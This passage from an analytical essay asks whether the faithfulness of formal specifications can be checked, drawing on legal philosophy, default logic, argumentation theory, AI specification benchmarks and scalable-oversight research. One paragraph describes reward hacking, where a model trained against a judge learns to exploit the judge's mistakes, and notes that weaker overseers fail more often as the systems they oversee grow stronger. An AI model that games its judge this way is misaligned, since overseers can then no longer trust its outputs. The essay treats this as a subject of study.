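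Kallel and El Louadi conclude that nobody can mechanize the checking of fidelity, even in principle. Their argument works against anyone who hopes to prove fidelity, but it doesn't show that fidelity is uncheckable, and its last step relies on people being able to judge it.

The second step also holds only for checks that have the strength of a proof. For example, a program could run the formal version of the town's benefit rule on a hundred past applications that officials have already decided, and list every case in which the formula and the officials disagree. Nobody would need a formal version of what the council meant. The check would still depend on human judgement, but on the officials' hundred fairly easy judgements about people instead of one hard judgement about a formula. A language model could also compare the wording of the rule with the formula, though its opinion would be fallible,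 as a human reader's is. Even with the regress, there can be a great deal of evidence that the formula matches what the council meant, so the phrase "unaided human judgement" is too strong.

The regress also doesn't show that the judge must be human, only that the last step can't be another derivation. If a formula is supposed to express what a council wants, the council ultimately decides whether it does, because the intention is its own. But the meaning of a standard mathematical conjecture depends on how mathematicians use its terms, and a sufficiently good AI system might judge that as reliably as a specialist.

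### How much judgement remains

Defenders of verification can reply that the remaining judgement is often small, as it was for the Riemann Hypothesis. Kallel and El Louadi accept that the statements people must read can be short. In OpenAI's August 2026 release of ten machine-checked results, the statements made up about a quarter of one per cent of the code, though understanding them took rare expertise. But Kallel and El Louadi worry that automation makes people less likely to read the statements at all. Someone who checked a proof line by line had to understand the objects in it, and so checked along the way that the theorem made sense. When a kernel checks the proof instead, that second check is lost unless it is somebody's job.

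AI systems could also help people find the places where their judgement matters. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to compare language models on mathematical problems that people can no longer grade as a whole. Models criticize each other's questions and answers, and every criticism has to include specific evidence, such as a counterexample or two incompatible readings of the question. If a panel of other models can't agree about a criticism, a person decides whether that one piece of evidence is sound. A model could similarly search for a resident to whom the town's rule and its formula give different answers, and show an official only that case. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that an answer that survives criticism may still be wrong.

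Independent formalizations are another source of evidence. Suppose two analysts translate the benefit rule separately, each misreads it one time in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right 81 per cent of the time and both wrong 1 per cent of the time. If a machine then proves their versions equivalent, the chance that they share a mistake is at most 1 in 82, compared with a 1 in 10 chance of error in a single translation. A disagreement would also be useful, because it would show where the wording is ambiguous. But the calculation depends on the mistakes being unrelated, so the 1979 demand for independence applies to translations as much as to programs. If both analysts assume that "earns" means before tax, because most people would, their agreement is no evidence that the council meant it. Two copies of the same AI model are even more likely to share a misreading.

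One can also reply that all communication ends in a judgement of this kind. A lawyer explains a contract in words that the client could also question, and a dictionary defines words using other words, yet people still understand each other. The regress therefore isn't unique to formal languages, and a formula is often less ambiguous than the sentence it replaces.

Smith would accept much of this, since he thinks partial models limit people and computers alike. But he sees a difference when instructions stop fitting the situation. We expect a person to notice, and a soldier who obeys an order to murder civilians can face a court martial. A program applies its specification to an unforeseen case exactly as it does to any other. So a misunderstanding that a sensible clerk would have corrected may, in verified software, affect every applicant until somebody complains.

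### Systems that have no coherent specification

The regress assumes there is a definite question for the formal statement to match. Galois, a formal verification company whose clients include government agencies, doubts that this is true of most software. Its *Specifications Don't Exist* illustrates this with a story about aliens who will destroy humanity unless it delivers a verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, within a year. That would be extremely expensive, but people know how to do it. If the aliens demanded a verified web browser instead, humanity could not comply, because nobody can state precisely what a web browser is supposed to do.

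The article lists five characteristics that the most useful formal specifications often have:

- They are mathematically clean, meaning that people can write them using fairly simple mathematical notions.
- They are easy to reason about, so people can use them to understand the system.
- They are encapsulated. The system has a clear boundary, and the specification describes what happens there.
- Designers and users broadly agree that the system should match them.
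- They are stable, so that they change little when the system changes.

Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers (programs that read structured data) and microkernels fit this description well and are also formal verification's success stories. Galois regards them as a tiny and unrepresentative niche. Most other systems have too many informal specifications, which are incomplete and contradict each other. A client asked for a specification of a giant system may offer a two-slide presentation or 7,000 pages of requirements. When the engineers find that the system departs from the document, the client says that it doesn't matter, or that the team changed that feature six months ago. When they ask whether the system should allow some behaviour, the client often hasn't thought about it, so the regress ends with someone who has no answer.

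The company's main example is PDF, which is hard to specify even though the PDF Association maintains a standard for it, billions of devices can open PDF files, and there are many programs and a huge number of documents to study. When a file won't open, people tend to blame the program that reads it, not the one that created it. Developers therefore make PDF readers repair faulty files. Each reader does this slightly differently, so two readers may show different contents for the same faulty file.

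Galois spent several years trying to formalize PDF as part of SafeDocs, a programme of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Galois's engineers worked closely with the PDF Association and built a new language, DaeDaLus, to describe document formats. In a large collection of files, they could identify some as malicious and some as closely following the standard, but they couldn't say whether the majority were good or bad.

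The resulting specification didn't describe the behaviour of real PDF readers, which differ from it and from each other. It also didn't set a norm, because it didn't capture what the engineers thought correct behaviour should be. Galois says it is unclear how anyone could turn it into a more rigorous specification that people would accept.

The article infers that no precise and coherent specification is possible for many systems. The PDF case supports the slightly weaker claim that PDF lacks a specification that is both coherent and acceptable to the people who use the format. The PDF Association could declare that only files which follow the standard exactly are PDFs, and engineers could presumably formalize that. The result would be coherent, but developers of PDF readers would ignore it because it would exclude many documents that people open every day. Many rules outside software could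 have the same problem. For example, a council could define "fair" housing allocation precisely, and residents could reject the definition. The article also notes that today's specifiable systems are specifiable only because of half a century of work on tools, so more systems may become specifiable.

### How well AI models write specifications

AI systems might take over some of the work of writing specifications. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. An AI agent received each problem in ordinary language and had to write two formal conditions for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. One condition defined which inputs are valid, and the other defined which outputs are correct. The agent could run Verus and three sample tests any number of times, within 75 minutes and a budget of $2.50 per problem.

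Grading the results was difficult without an expert's model answer for each problem. The team extended Verus so that it could run a specification on concrete examples, then checked whether each specification accepted the correct examples and rejected the incorrect ones. The correct examples came largely from the contest's official tests. Most of the incorrect ones came from "hacks", inputs that contestants devise to break each other's solutions. Some hacks are invalid inputs, which a faithful specification must reject. Others cause a contestant's program to give a wrong answer, which the specification must also reject. Each problem had well over 200 tests on average, and a specification had to pass all of them.

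| Model | Passed every test (%) | Accepted everything it should (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8 | 76.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1 | 58.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3 | 31.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5 | 24.8 |

The gap between the columns comes from specifications that accept everything they should but also something they should reject. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote such specifications for nearly a fifth of all problems. The last three models, which are openly released, scored low partly because they had trouble with the language, and many of their specifications didn't compile.

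Agarwal and colleagues found three recurring kinds of failure in specifications, which they illustrate with a search task. The program receives a sorted list and a number, and must return the position where the number first occurs, or −1 if it is absent. A specification may omit an assumption about the input, for example that the list is sorted, and a correct program would then fail because it would be required to handle unsorted lists. A specification may reject valid outputs, for example by not allowing −1, which would also make a correct program fail. Or it may accept wrong outputs, for example by allowing any position that contains the number, and an incorrect program would then pass.

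A model that could solve a problem could not always specify it. The team looked at 187 problems that had a single correct output per input and for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification. It wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them. When asked to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 faulty ones that compiled, or about a quarter. This is a reason to be cautious about using a language model as the final check on fidelity, at least when it is checking its own work.

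The models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. But contest problems are much easier to specify than most requests. The people who write them have already settled which inputs are allowed and what counts as a correct answer, because a computer has to judge thousands of submissions. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model translates a clear intention, which the clients in the Galois article had not yet formed.

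### When proofs become cheap

Until recently, the cost of proof determined what people verified. *Proofs in the wild* (2024), a set of slides on the economics of verification, attributes the field's successes to very restricted properties, very small systems or huge amounts of labour. Other projects cost more than they were worth. If AI systems make proofs nearly free, many of these projects will become worthwhile, including some that don't involve software. Galois expects that people would then quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and get stuck, because even a good AI model can't determine what they should want.

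Some of the remaining work can also get cheaper. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) describes a low-cost method for grading specifications against records of what a running system did. This helps engineers describe an existing system, but the records don't show whether the system was doing the right thing. If a town's software had underpaid residents for years, a specification that matched its records perfectly would require it to keep underpaying them.

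Galois suggests looking for partial specifications that are immediately useful, as test cases are, instead of insisting on a complete account that may not exist. Kallel and El Louadi want organizations to make specification review a named role, with particular people and time set aside for it, because they expect nobody will do it otherwise. In both proposals, the scarce resource is the time of people who know what a system is for.

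## The objection that practical judgement cannot be reduced to rules

Some philosophers believe that good practical decisions don't come from rules. On this view, a council's officials couldn't write rules that would produce good housing decisions, even if they had all the time they needed and knew exactly what they wanted from their policy. If these philosophers are right, more money and better AI models still wouldn't produce a specification that a machine could check such decisions against. The arguments for this view come from the philosophy of language, ethics and early research on artificial intelligence, and each needs its own reply.

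### Words that leave new cases undecided

In his 1945 paper *Verifiability*, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann asked how one could verify the statement "There is a cat next door". One could look into the room, touch the animal and make it purr. But suppose it later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. Would it be a cat with extraordinary properties, or a member of a new species? *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) turns Waismann's idea into a definition. A word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither people's use of the word so far nor any other fact determines whether the word applies.

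Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" and "pink" are vague because people use them in a fluctuating way. People can fix vagueness by agreeing, for example, that a man is tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. "Gold" isn't vague, but chemists might one day find a substance that passes every chemical test for gold and also emits a new sort of radiation. People define a word in the respects that currently matter to them, and there are always others they haven't thought of. In Waismann's words, "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot." Zeifert, in *Rethinking Hart*, quotes Waismann's conclusion that "a margin of uncertainty" will always remain about when a statement concerning a material object is true.

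These examples are fanciful, but Shapiro and Roberts also quote a real one from a dictionary of philosophy. The word "mother" seemed to have a definite meaning until doctors could transfer an egg from one woman to another. The woman who produces the egg, the woman who carries the child and the woman who raises it may now be three different people, and the word's earlier use doesn't determine which of them is the "real" mother.

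Open texture is easily confused with ignorance. Someone who sees a strange animal may not know whether it is a cat, even though a genetic test would show that it is. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann for not separating questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. Many philosophers would also reject his example of gold. They think "gold" refers to whatever has a certain underlying nature, now identified by its atomic number, so scientists can discover whether a new substance qualifies. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on this, but they note that people classify things for many purposes. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, for example, while biologists group them with oranges. Terms such as "resident" and "reasonable notice" serve practical purposes, and no laboratory could discover an underlying nature that defines them.

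The best-known legal example comes from the English philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. A rule forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. It plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart held that every general word has a core of settled meaning, since people could not communicate otherwise, and a "penumbra" of debatable cases around it. In the penumbra, applying the rule "cannot be a matter of logical deduction", because the deduction needs a premise such as "roller skates are vehicles", and someone has to decide whether to accept it. Hart thought such decisions could still be rational if people made them in light of the rule's purpose.

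A formal language hides this need for a decision. In first-order logic, each object either is a "Vehicle" or isn't, so a Lean user can prove in one line that roller skates are vehicles or are not vehicles. The theorem doesn't help the park keeper, and a reader might take it to mean that the question already has an answer.

One reply is that people can make the rule precise. Hart himself describes a definition that a judge might extract from the standard case: a vehicle is normally used on land, can carry a person and can propel itself. In symbols, with ↔ meaning "if and only if":

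∀x (Vehicle(x) ↔ (UsedOnLand(x) ∧ CarriesPerson(x) ∧ SelfPropelled(x)))

A machine can now derive an answer for anything whose three features are known. The definition bans an electric toy car and allows bicycles and aeroplanes. Hart offers this as an example of bad judging, because the judge who adopts the definition has ignored its consequences. If the council made the rule to protect pedestrians, it may well have wanted to keep fast bicycles out. The judge has made the rule more precise by changing it, since the original left open whether bicycles were allowed.

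This can be worth accepting. Legislators accept it when they add a speed limit to a duty to drive carefully, because drivers and police then know what is allowed. Hart mentions a similar reason for reading criminal statutes in their most obvious sense, that it is fairer to the ordinary person, even if it defeats other aims. He cites a 1931 case in which the US Supreme Court decided that an aeroplane was not a "vehicle" under a law against taking stolen vehicles across state lines.

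But the new definition uses words that have open texture too. "Self-propelled", for example, may or may not cover an electric bicycle whose motor runs only while the rider pedals. Shapiro and Roberts note that a community can decide such a case, use the word in two senses or invent new terms, and that some openness can remain whichever it does. They also say that people can make a term precise enough for the purpose at hand. Waismann's argument therefore rules out a definition that will never need revision, but not one that is precise enough for most councils.

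A more cautious approach is to formalize only the settled cases. The program would ban cars, admit prams and refer everything else to a person. Hart's theory supports this, since he insists that "even if there are borderlines, there must first be lines". The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller doubted that the meanings of single words could determine even the settled cases. As Schauer (2008) explains, Fuller imagined people wanting to install a truck in perfect working order in the park as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, yet Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule covered it without considering the rule's purpose. The truck is a worse problem for a cautious program than the roller skates, because the program would refer the skates to a person but reject the truck automatically. The town would therefore also need a way to appeal against the answers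 that looked easy.

### Judgement without principles

Open texture concerns the words in a rule. A different argument, which goes back to Aristotle, is that no set of rules, however clearly worded, captures what a person of good judgement knows. McDowell (1979) gives a modern version in *Virtue and Reason*. He starts with the practical syllogism, a form of explanation that resembles the derivation about Ana's benefit. In it, a conclusion about what to do follows from a general premise about how one should behave and a particular premise about the situation. If a good person's outlook consisted of such general premises, a machine could check their decisions.

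McDowell thinks practical judgement cannot be reduced to rules. He cites Aristotle's view that the best generalizations about how to behave hold only for the most part. If a thoughtful person wrote out their moral outlook as a code, McDowell says, they would sooner or later meet a case in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". They need not have changed their mind, since the code may never have captured what they thought.

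In one of McDowell's examples, someone misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. A short syllogism explains the choice by combining the person's concern for their friends' welfare with the fact that this friend needs comfort. But the person may also have had concerns that favoured a different action, such as a promise to the host or another guest's right to something. McDowell argues that no ranking of concerns fixed in advance would always put the right one first. A good person sees one fact about the situation as salient, and this determines which syllogism applies. A proof assistant could check the syllogism, but only after the person had made the difficult judgement.

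The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a related argument about skill. Learner drivers follow rules that an instructor can state, such as changing gear at a certain speed. According to Dreyfus, experienced drivers respond to the whole situation without consulting any rules. If asked how they drive, they tend to recite the rules they learned as beginners. He concluded that programmers who interviewed experts and turned their answers into rules would produce a competent program at best.

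An obvious reply is that good judgement may follow rules nobody has found yet. People can follow rules they can't state. Most native English speakers put adjectives in the usual order ("a big red bus") without being able to explain the order, but linguists can write down much of the grammar. An expert's brain is also a physical system, so some program might reproduce its decisions.

McDowell answers with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to "add 2" writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, and insists that this is going on in the same way. Everything the pupil wrote up to 1000 fits both the rule we had in mind and the pupil's. So we go beyond our evidence when we credit someone with a hidden rule that guides all their future steps. We are right to be confident that most people will write 1002, but McDowell thinks our confidence rests on people's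 shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing, and that a hidden rule adds nothing to it.

He adds that children learn what kindness is from a few examples and some talk about them. If their understanding consisted of a universal formula, they would have to guess one that their teachers had never stated. A simpler explanation is that the examples make them sensitive to certain similarities between situations.

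The Wittgenstein example does not establish the case against formal verification, because it applies to arithmetic as much as to ethics, and proof assistants work well for arithmetic. McDowell says in a note that mathematics has no hard cases, meaning disagreements about whether a concept applies that argument cannot resolve. If people agreed about kindness as reliably as they agree about adding 2, the concept's dependence on a shared sense of similarity would hardly matter in practice. The objection rests instead on McDowell's claim that any code will give some verdicts its author would reject. Experience supports this claim, but McDowell does not prove it. He says only that the opposite should seem "quite implausible" to an unprejudiced reader.

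Language models lend some support to the point about learning, since they learn from examples to apply words such as "kind" to new cases without being given a formula. This also counts against the view that machines cannot make judgements without stated principles. McDowell's argument does not depend on that view, since he accepts that a physical mechanism might explain what people do.

However, a mechanism can produce judgements without specifying what makes them good. Suppose engineers copied an experienced housing officer's judgement into a neural network. They could then prove that the network outputs "refuse" for a certain application. To prove that the refusal was right, they would need an independent statement of what makes a refusal right, which McDowell says nobody can write. So the reply rebuts the idea that only people can judge well, but it doesn't give a proof checker anything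 to check the judgement against.

One can also write less ambitious rules. "If a friend needs comfort, that is a reason to go to them" has far fewer exceptions than "If a friend needs comfort, go to them." People could probably write a useful list of such reasons, though a person would still have to weigh them when they conflict.

McDowell thinks argument is still possible when people disagree about hard cases. One person may redescribe the situation until the other sees it differently, or remind them what the disputed concept is for. He considers these appeals to reason, although they never compel agreement as a proof does. A checker that accepted only proofs would have to reject all such appeals, including the good ones.

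### Conclusions that new facts overturn

Computer scientists met a related difficulty when they tried to write common sense in logic. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* traces its first discussion to John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes in 1969. They wanted to prove that a man who looks up a friend's number in the telephone book and dials it will end up talking to the friend. The proof failed because their premises did not imply that the man still had a telephone after looking up the number, or that the friend was still at home. They could add these facts by hand, but with n possible actions and m facts that might change, they might need as many as m × n statements about what does not change, or 2,000 statements for 20 actions and 100 facts. This is the technical frame problem. Philosophers also use the name for the broader question of how anyone can tell which facts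 are relevant to a decision without going through them all. McDowell's good person can do this, seeing at once that a friend's distress is what matters.

McCarthy and Hayes also noticed that the plan could fail in many ways. Someone might have torn the page out of the book or inked over the number, the telephone company might have printed it wrongly, or the friend might have fallen ill. They could add a condition to rule out each failure, but they could always think of more. Researchers now call this the qualification problem. One response was to write down as much common sense as possible. The best-known attempt, the CYC project, used huge resources and produced rather unimpressive results, according to *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*.

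Both problems arise because ordinary logic is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. This is useful in mathematics, where a new theorem can't undermine an old one, but it is a nuisance in everyday reasoning. Suppose the town learns that Ana's benefit claim duplicates one it has already paid. Line 7 of her derivation, which states that the benefit is due, still follows from lines 1 to 3. Adding the premise that the benefit is not due would only make the premises contradictory, so an official has to change the rule.

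Nearly all practical reasoning is defeasible, meaning that new information may force someone to withdraw the conclusion even though none of the premises was false. In 1982 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued that logic was unsuitable for common sense, giving the example that birds can fly unless they are ostriches, or dead, or exceptions of some other kind. *A Bird Can Fly* (1982) responded with circumscription, a method that assumes there are no more exceptions than the known facts require. Circumscription is one of several nonmonotonic logics, in which a new premise can remove a conclusion but the rules are still exact and a machine can apply them.

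### A default rule about a promise

*A Logic for Default Reasoning* (Reiter, 1979) adds default rules to ordinary facts and treats the conclusions drawn from these rules as beliefs that later observations may overturn. The notes *Reiter's logic for default reasoning* explain that each rule has a prerequisite, justifications and a consequent. One may conclude the consequent if one has established the prerequisite and can assume the justifications without contradicting anything else one accepts.

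Suppose Omar has promised to meet Lena at noon, and a promise to meet someone binds unless there is an emergency. With ¬ for "not", one can write this as:

Promised : ¬Emergency / Obliged

Here "Promised" is the prerequisite, "¬Emergency" is the justification and "Obliged" is the consequent. The rule works as follows.

1. The only known fact is Promised. The prerequisite holds, and nothing known contradicts ¬Emergency. The rule therefore applies, and Omar is obliged to go.
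2. Omar learns that there is an emergency, so the facts are now Promised and Emergency. The assumption ¬Emergency contradicts the second fact. The rule no longer applies, and the conclusion Obliged disappears.

Omar still promised and the rule is the same, so nobody had to retract a premise. An ordinary rule, "if Promised and ¬Emergency, then Obliged", would have required him to prove first that there was no emergency, whereas the default requires only that he has no information that there was one.

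The second step establishes only that this rule no longer obliges Omar to go, not that he is free to stay away. Whether the rule applies also depends on how somebody describes the facts. If Omar learns that his daughter is in hospital and records just that, the default still applies, because nothing connects "in hospital" with "emergency". Somebody has to add that connection, and not every hospital visit is an emergency.

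Defaults can deal with much of the frame problem. Reiter surveys several kinds in *On Reasoning by Default*. One, the "frame default", roughly lets one assume that an action leaves a fact unchanged unless there is information that it doesn't, so one general rule can replace the 2,000 statements. Another, the closed world assumption, treats a statement as false if one can't derive it. With it, the town could conclude that a resident earning 1,200 is not owed the benefit, which didn't follow from the original formula.

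Plausible default rules may have consequences that nobody wanted. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described a case in which someone loads a gun, waits for a while and fires it at a man. If facts persist by default, the gun should stay loaded and the man should die. But the defaults also permit the conclusion that the gun somehow became unloaded during the wait and the man survived. People reject that conclusion because they know that guns don't unload themselves, and the defaults didn't express that knowledge in a usable form.

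Checking is also harder than in ordinary logic. Applying a default requires knowing that an assumption contradicts nothing else, and no general procedure can establish this for first-order logic. A machine can easily do it in a small example such as Omar's promise, and researchers often restrict the language so that it stays possible. A kernel that only compares each line of a derivation with earlier lines would not be enough to check a default.

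### Arguments that attack other arguments

People often discuss exceptions by objecting to an argument and then objecting to the objection. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gives a mathematical account of which arguments survive this. An argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which others. Dung ignores what the arguments contain. He uses the following definitions:

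- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no argument in it attacks another argument in it, or itself.
- An argument is acceptable with respect to a set if the set attacks every attacker of the argument. In other words, the set defends it.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all of its members.

Suppose Omar and his wife are discussing whether he should meet Lena.

- A: Omar should go, because he promised.
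- B: The promise doesn't bind him, because their daughter is at the hospital and that is an emergency.
- C: It isn't an emergency, because she is there for a routine appointment.

C attacks B, and B attacks A. The procedure for finding the accepted arguments starts with the empty set, collects every argument that the set defends, and repeats with the new set until nothing changes.

1. The empty set attacks nothing, so it defends only arguments that have no attackers. C is the only one. The new set is {C}.
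2. C still has no attackers. B is the only attacker of A, and C attacks B, so {C} defends A. Nothing in the set attacks C, so {C} doesn't defend B. The new set is {A, C}.
3. Repeating the step with {A, C} gives {A, C} again, so the procedure stops.

Omar should go. B defeated A until C restored it. Dung calls the result of this procedure the grounded extension. It represents a sceptical reasoner, who accepts only what the procedure forces. Dung also defines a preferred extension, which is an admissible set not contained in any larger admissible set. In this example, both extensions are {A, C}.

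Suppose Omar's wife has just spoken to a doctor and offers a new argument, D, that the routine appointment was last week and an ambulance brought their daughter in today. D attacks C. The same procedure accepts D, then B, and ends with {B, D}. D has overturned the earlier conclusion, as it should in defeasible reasoning.

The result may also be a tie. In a standard example that Dung uses, one argument is that Richard Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and another is that he was not because he was a Republican. Each attacks the other. The grounded extension is empty, and there are two preferred extensions with one argument each. Either position is therefore defensible, and the mathematics doesn't determine which to accept.

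Dung proved that many logics for reasoning with exceptions, including Reiter's, are special cases of his theory. But he writes that the theory's correctness as an account of good argument cannot be "proved" formally and can be supported only by relevant and convincing examples. People therefore have to judge whether his definitions fit, which is the grounding regress again.

The verdict also depends on which attacks are listed. Suppose B attacks C as well, because Omar's wife thinks the hospital's urgency casts doubt on the claim that the visit is routine. The grounded extension is then empty, and there are two preferred extensions, {A, C} and {B}. A machine can compute the extensions correctly with or without this attack, but it can't determine from the framework whether B really is an objection to C.

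### Betting prices and coherent probabilities

Many practical judgements are matters of degree. Probability theory lets people express these judgements and has its own consistency test, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s. They connected a person's probability for an event with the price that person considers fair for a bet on it. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.7 should be willing to buy or sell the ticket for 0.7.

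Suppose this person also considers 0.5 a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if it does not rain. A bookmaker sells this person both tickets.

| | It rains | It does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| Price of both tickets | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Payment from the rain ticket | 1 | 0 |
| Payment from the no-rain ticket | 0 | 1 |
| Result | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The buyer loses 0.2 whatever the weather. If the prices added up to less than 1, the bookmaker would buy both tickets instead and again make a certain profit. Prices of 0.7 and 0.3 add up to exactly 1, so neither strategy works. Probabilities are coherent if they rule out every such guaranteed loss. The possibility of a certain loss shows that the person has valued the same thing in two incompatible ways, even if nobody gambles.

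Prices of 0.01 and 0.99 are coherent too. Someone who considers rain almost impossible passes the test even under black clouds during the monsoon. Showing that their probability is poor would require evidence about the weather, such as a comparison of past forecasts with what happened.

The test becomes more useful when there are more than two possibilities. An official might give a 30 per cent chance that a building project will be late and a 40 per cent chance that it will be both late and over budget. Each figure might sound reasonable in its own report, but together they are incoherent, because the project can't be late and over budget without being late. In a plan with hundreds of linked estimates, a machine could find such mistakes much more reliably than a person.

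Using probabilities still requires judgement about where the numbers come from. McCarthy and Hayes objected in 1969 that people ordinarily lack the information to assign probabilities. An official can always supply a number when a form requires one, and a coherence test does not distinguish a guess from an estimate based on years of records.

### How much these checks are worth

A machine can check whether someone has followed the rules of default logic, Dung's frameworks or probability theory, but it can't check in the same way whether they chose the right defaults, attacks or probabilities. Ana's claim had the same gap, but in practical reasoning more of the difficulty lies in the premises, because a default may omit the only exception that matters in the case at hand.

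The new logics therefore answer the objection from defeasibility better than they answer McDowell. Defaults express something close to Aristotle's generalizations that hold "for the most part", so exceptions no longer prevent anyone from formalizing a rule. But "emergency" has open texture, and recognizing an emergency takes the kind of judgement that McDowell describes. He anticipated this reply in a note, where he says that if people do find a universal formula, it will contain terms with hard cases of their own.

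Even so, a consistency check can help when people have made more judgements than they can keep in mind. Two officials may each apply a sensible default to the same application and reach opposite conclusions. A machine can find the conflict before the applicant does. People who formalize statutes rely on such checks when they write a general rule and its exceptions as separate provisions.

A machine can also identify which judgements affect the conclusion. In the original three-argument example, removing B's attack on A leaves the accepted set unchanged at {A, C}. Removing C's attack on B changes it to {B, C}, so Omar's promise no longer justifies going. Whether he should go therefore depends on whether C defeats B, and he and his wife should concentrate on that question. In a dispute with two hundred arguments, finding the judgements that matter by hand would be impractical.

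People may satisfy the check in the wrong way. The person with prices of 0.7 and 0.5 can become coherent by lowering the second price to 0.3 or the first to 0.5. If rain is very likely, lowering the first price makes a good estimate worse, but either change passes the test. Someone who wants to reach a particular conclusion can likewise add or remove defaults until the machine derives it. The output will look as rigorous as if they had chosen the defaults honestly.

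How useful a check is therefore depends on where mistakes are likely. In a tax office with thousands of interacting rules, many mistakes will be unnoticed conflicts that a machine can find. Omar has only one promise and one possible emergency to consider, so his reasoning was unlikely to be inconsistent, and he would learn more by phoning the hospital than by checking it.

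## The view that reasoning can be checked without a formal specification

People check a great deal of reasoning without a formal specification. Examiners mark essays and juries listen to both sides of a case, although nobody has written down formally what makes an essay good or a defence convincing. Some AI researchers think people could check AI systems' reasoning in the same way. They think a reliable check requires a judge, human or machine, who is better at spotting bad answers than the reasoner is at disguising them.

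### Producing an answer and checking it

Many answers, like proofs, are easier to check than to produce. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, compare this to the distinction between P and NP in complexity theory. P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check quickly. Similarly, a person who couldn't steer a robot through a backflip can still see whether it did one.

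*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models show the same gap in creative writing, which has no correct answer. A model wrote several stories for one prompt, compared them in pairs and chose the one that won most often. If the chosen story is better on average than a single attempt, the model can recognize quality that it can't reliably produce. The chosen stories beat single attempts more than half the time, even when the model had only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was greater for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion. Another model, GPT-5.2, decided which stories were better, so these results depend on its taste.

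Checking an answer isn't always easier than producing one. In an example from Irving and colleagues, someone asks where to go on holiday and gets the answer "Alaska". The traveller can check that Alaska is pleasant in summer, but can't tell whether somewhere else would be better without considering the alternatives. A flaw may also be too subtle for the judge to notice, or depend on evidence that the judge hasn't seen.

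The reasoner may also adapt to the judge. In the story experiment, the model had not been trained to write stories that would fool its own comparisons. Training a model to maximize a judge's score favors whatever scores well, including answers that exploit the judge's mistakes. This is called reward hacking, and it can close a gap that existed before training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier research on four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. In all four, the overseer succeeded less often as the system it oversaw grew stronger.

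### Scoring forecasts against what happened

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score probability forecasts against events. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

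Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p. The score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster's report affects only the term (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting what they believe, and scoring rules with this property are called proper. Someone who believes 0.8 expects a score of 0.16 from reporting 0.8, 0.20 from reporting 1 and 0.25 from reporting 0.5.

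Many plausible rules are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the same person would expect a penalty of 0.32 from reporting 0.8 and only 0.20 from reporting 1, so they would do better by exaggerating.

Scores also reveal errors that a coherence test misses. The coherent forecaster who gave rain a probability of 0.01 during the monsoon scores about 0.98 when it rains. A single score is weak evidence, since an event sensibly given a probability of 0.8 should still not happen one time in five. Luck matters much less over hundreds of forecasts.

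This guarantee means that forecasters who want the best expected score have no reason to misreport their beliefs, but those beliefs may still be badly mistaken. The guarantee fails if the forecaster can influence the event. It also fails if only the winner of a contest gets a prize, because a bold forecast may then be the best way to finish first.

The judge in this method only has to record what happened, so a persuasive forecaster has little to exploit. But somebody must first ask a question with a clear outcome, such as "Will fewer than 500 households be on the waiting list on 1 January?" rather than "Will the council's housing policy succeed?" This requires a small specification of the outcome, but not of the reasoning. No later event directly settles what would have happened under a policy that the council rejected, or whether its policy is fair.

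A proof establishes its conclusion, given the premises, before anyone acts on it. A forecaster's record accumulates after the forecasts are made, and it supports trust in the next forecast only if the new question resembles the old ones. The record also does not show whether the forecaster reasoned well, since poor reasoning can still produce good forecasts.

### Grading answers with rubrics

Many useful answers are never proved right or wrong by events. Teachers grade such work with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria, and AI developers have adopted the idea. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria that are explicit, organized, separable and open to independent checking.

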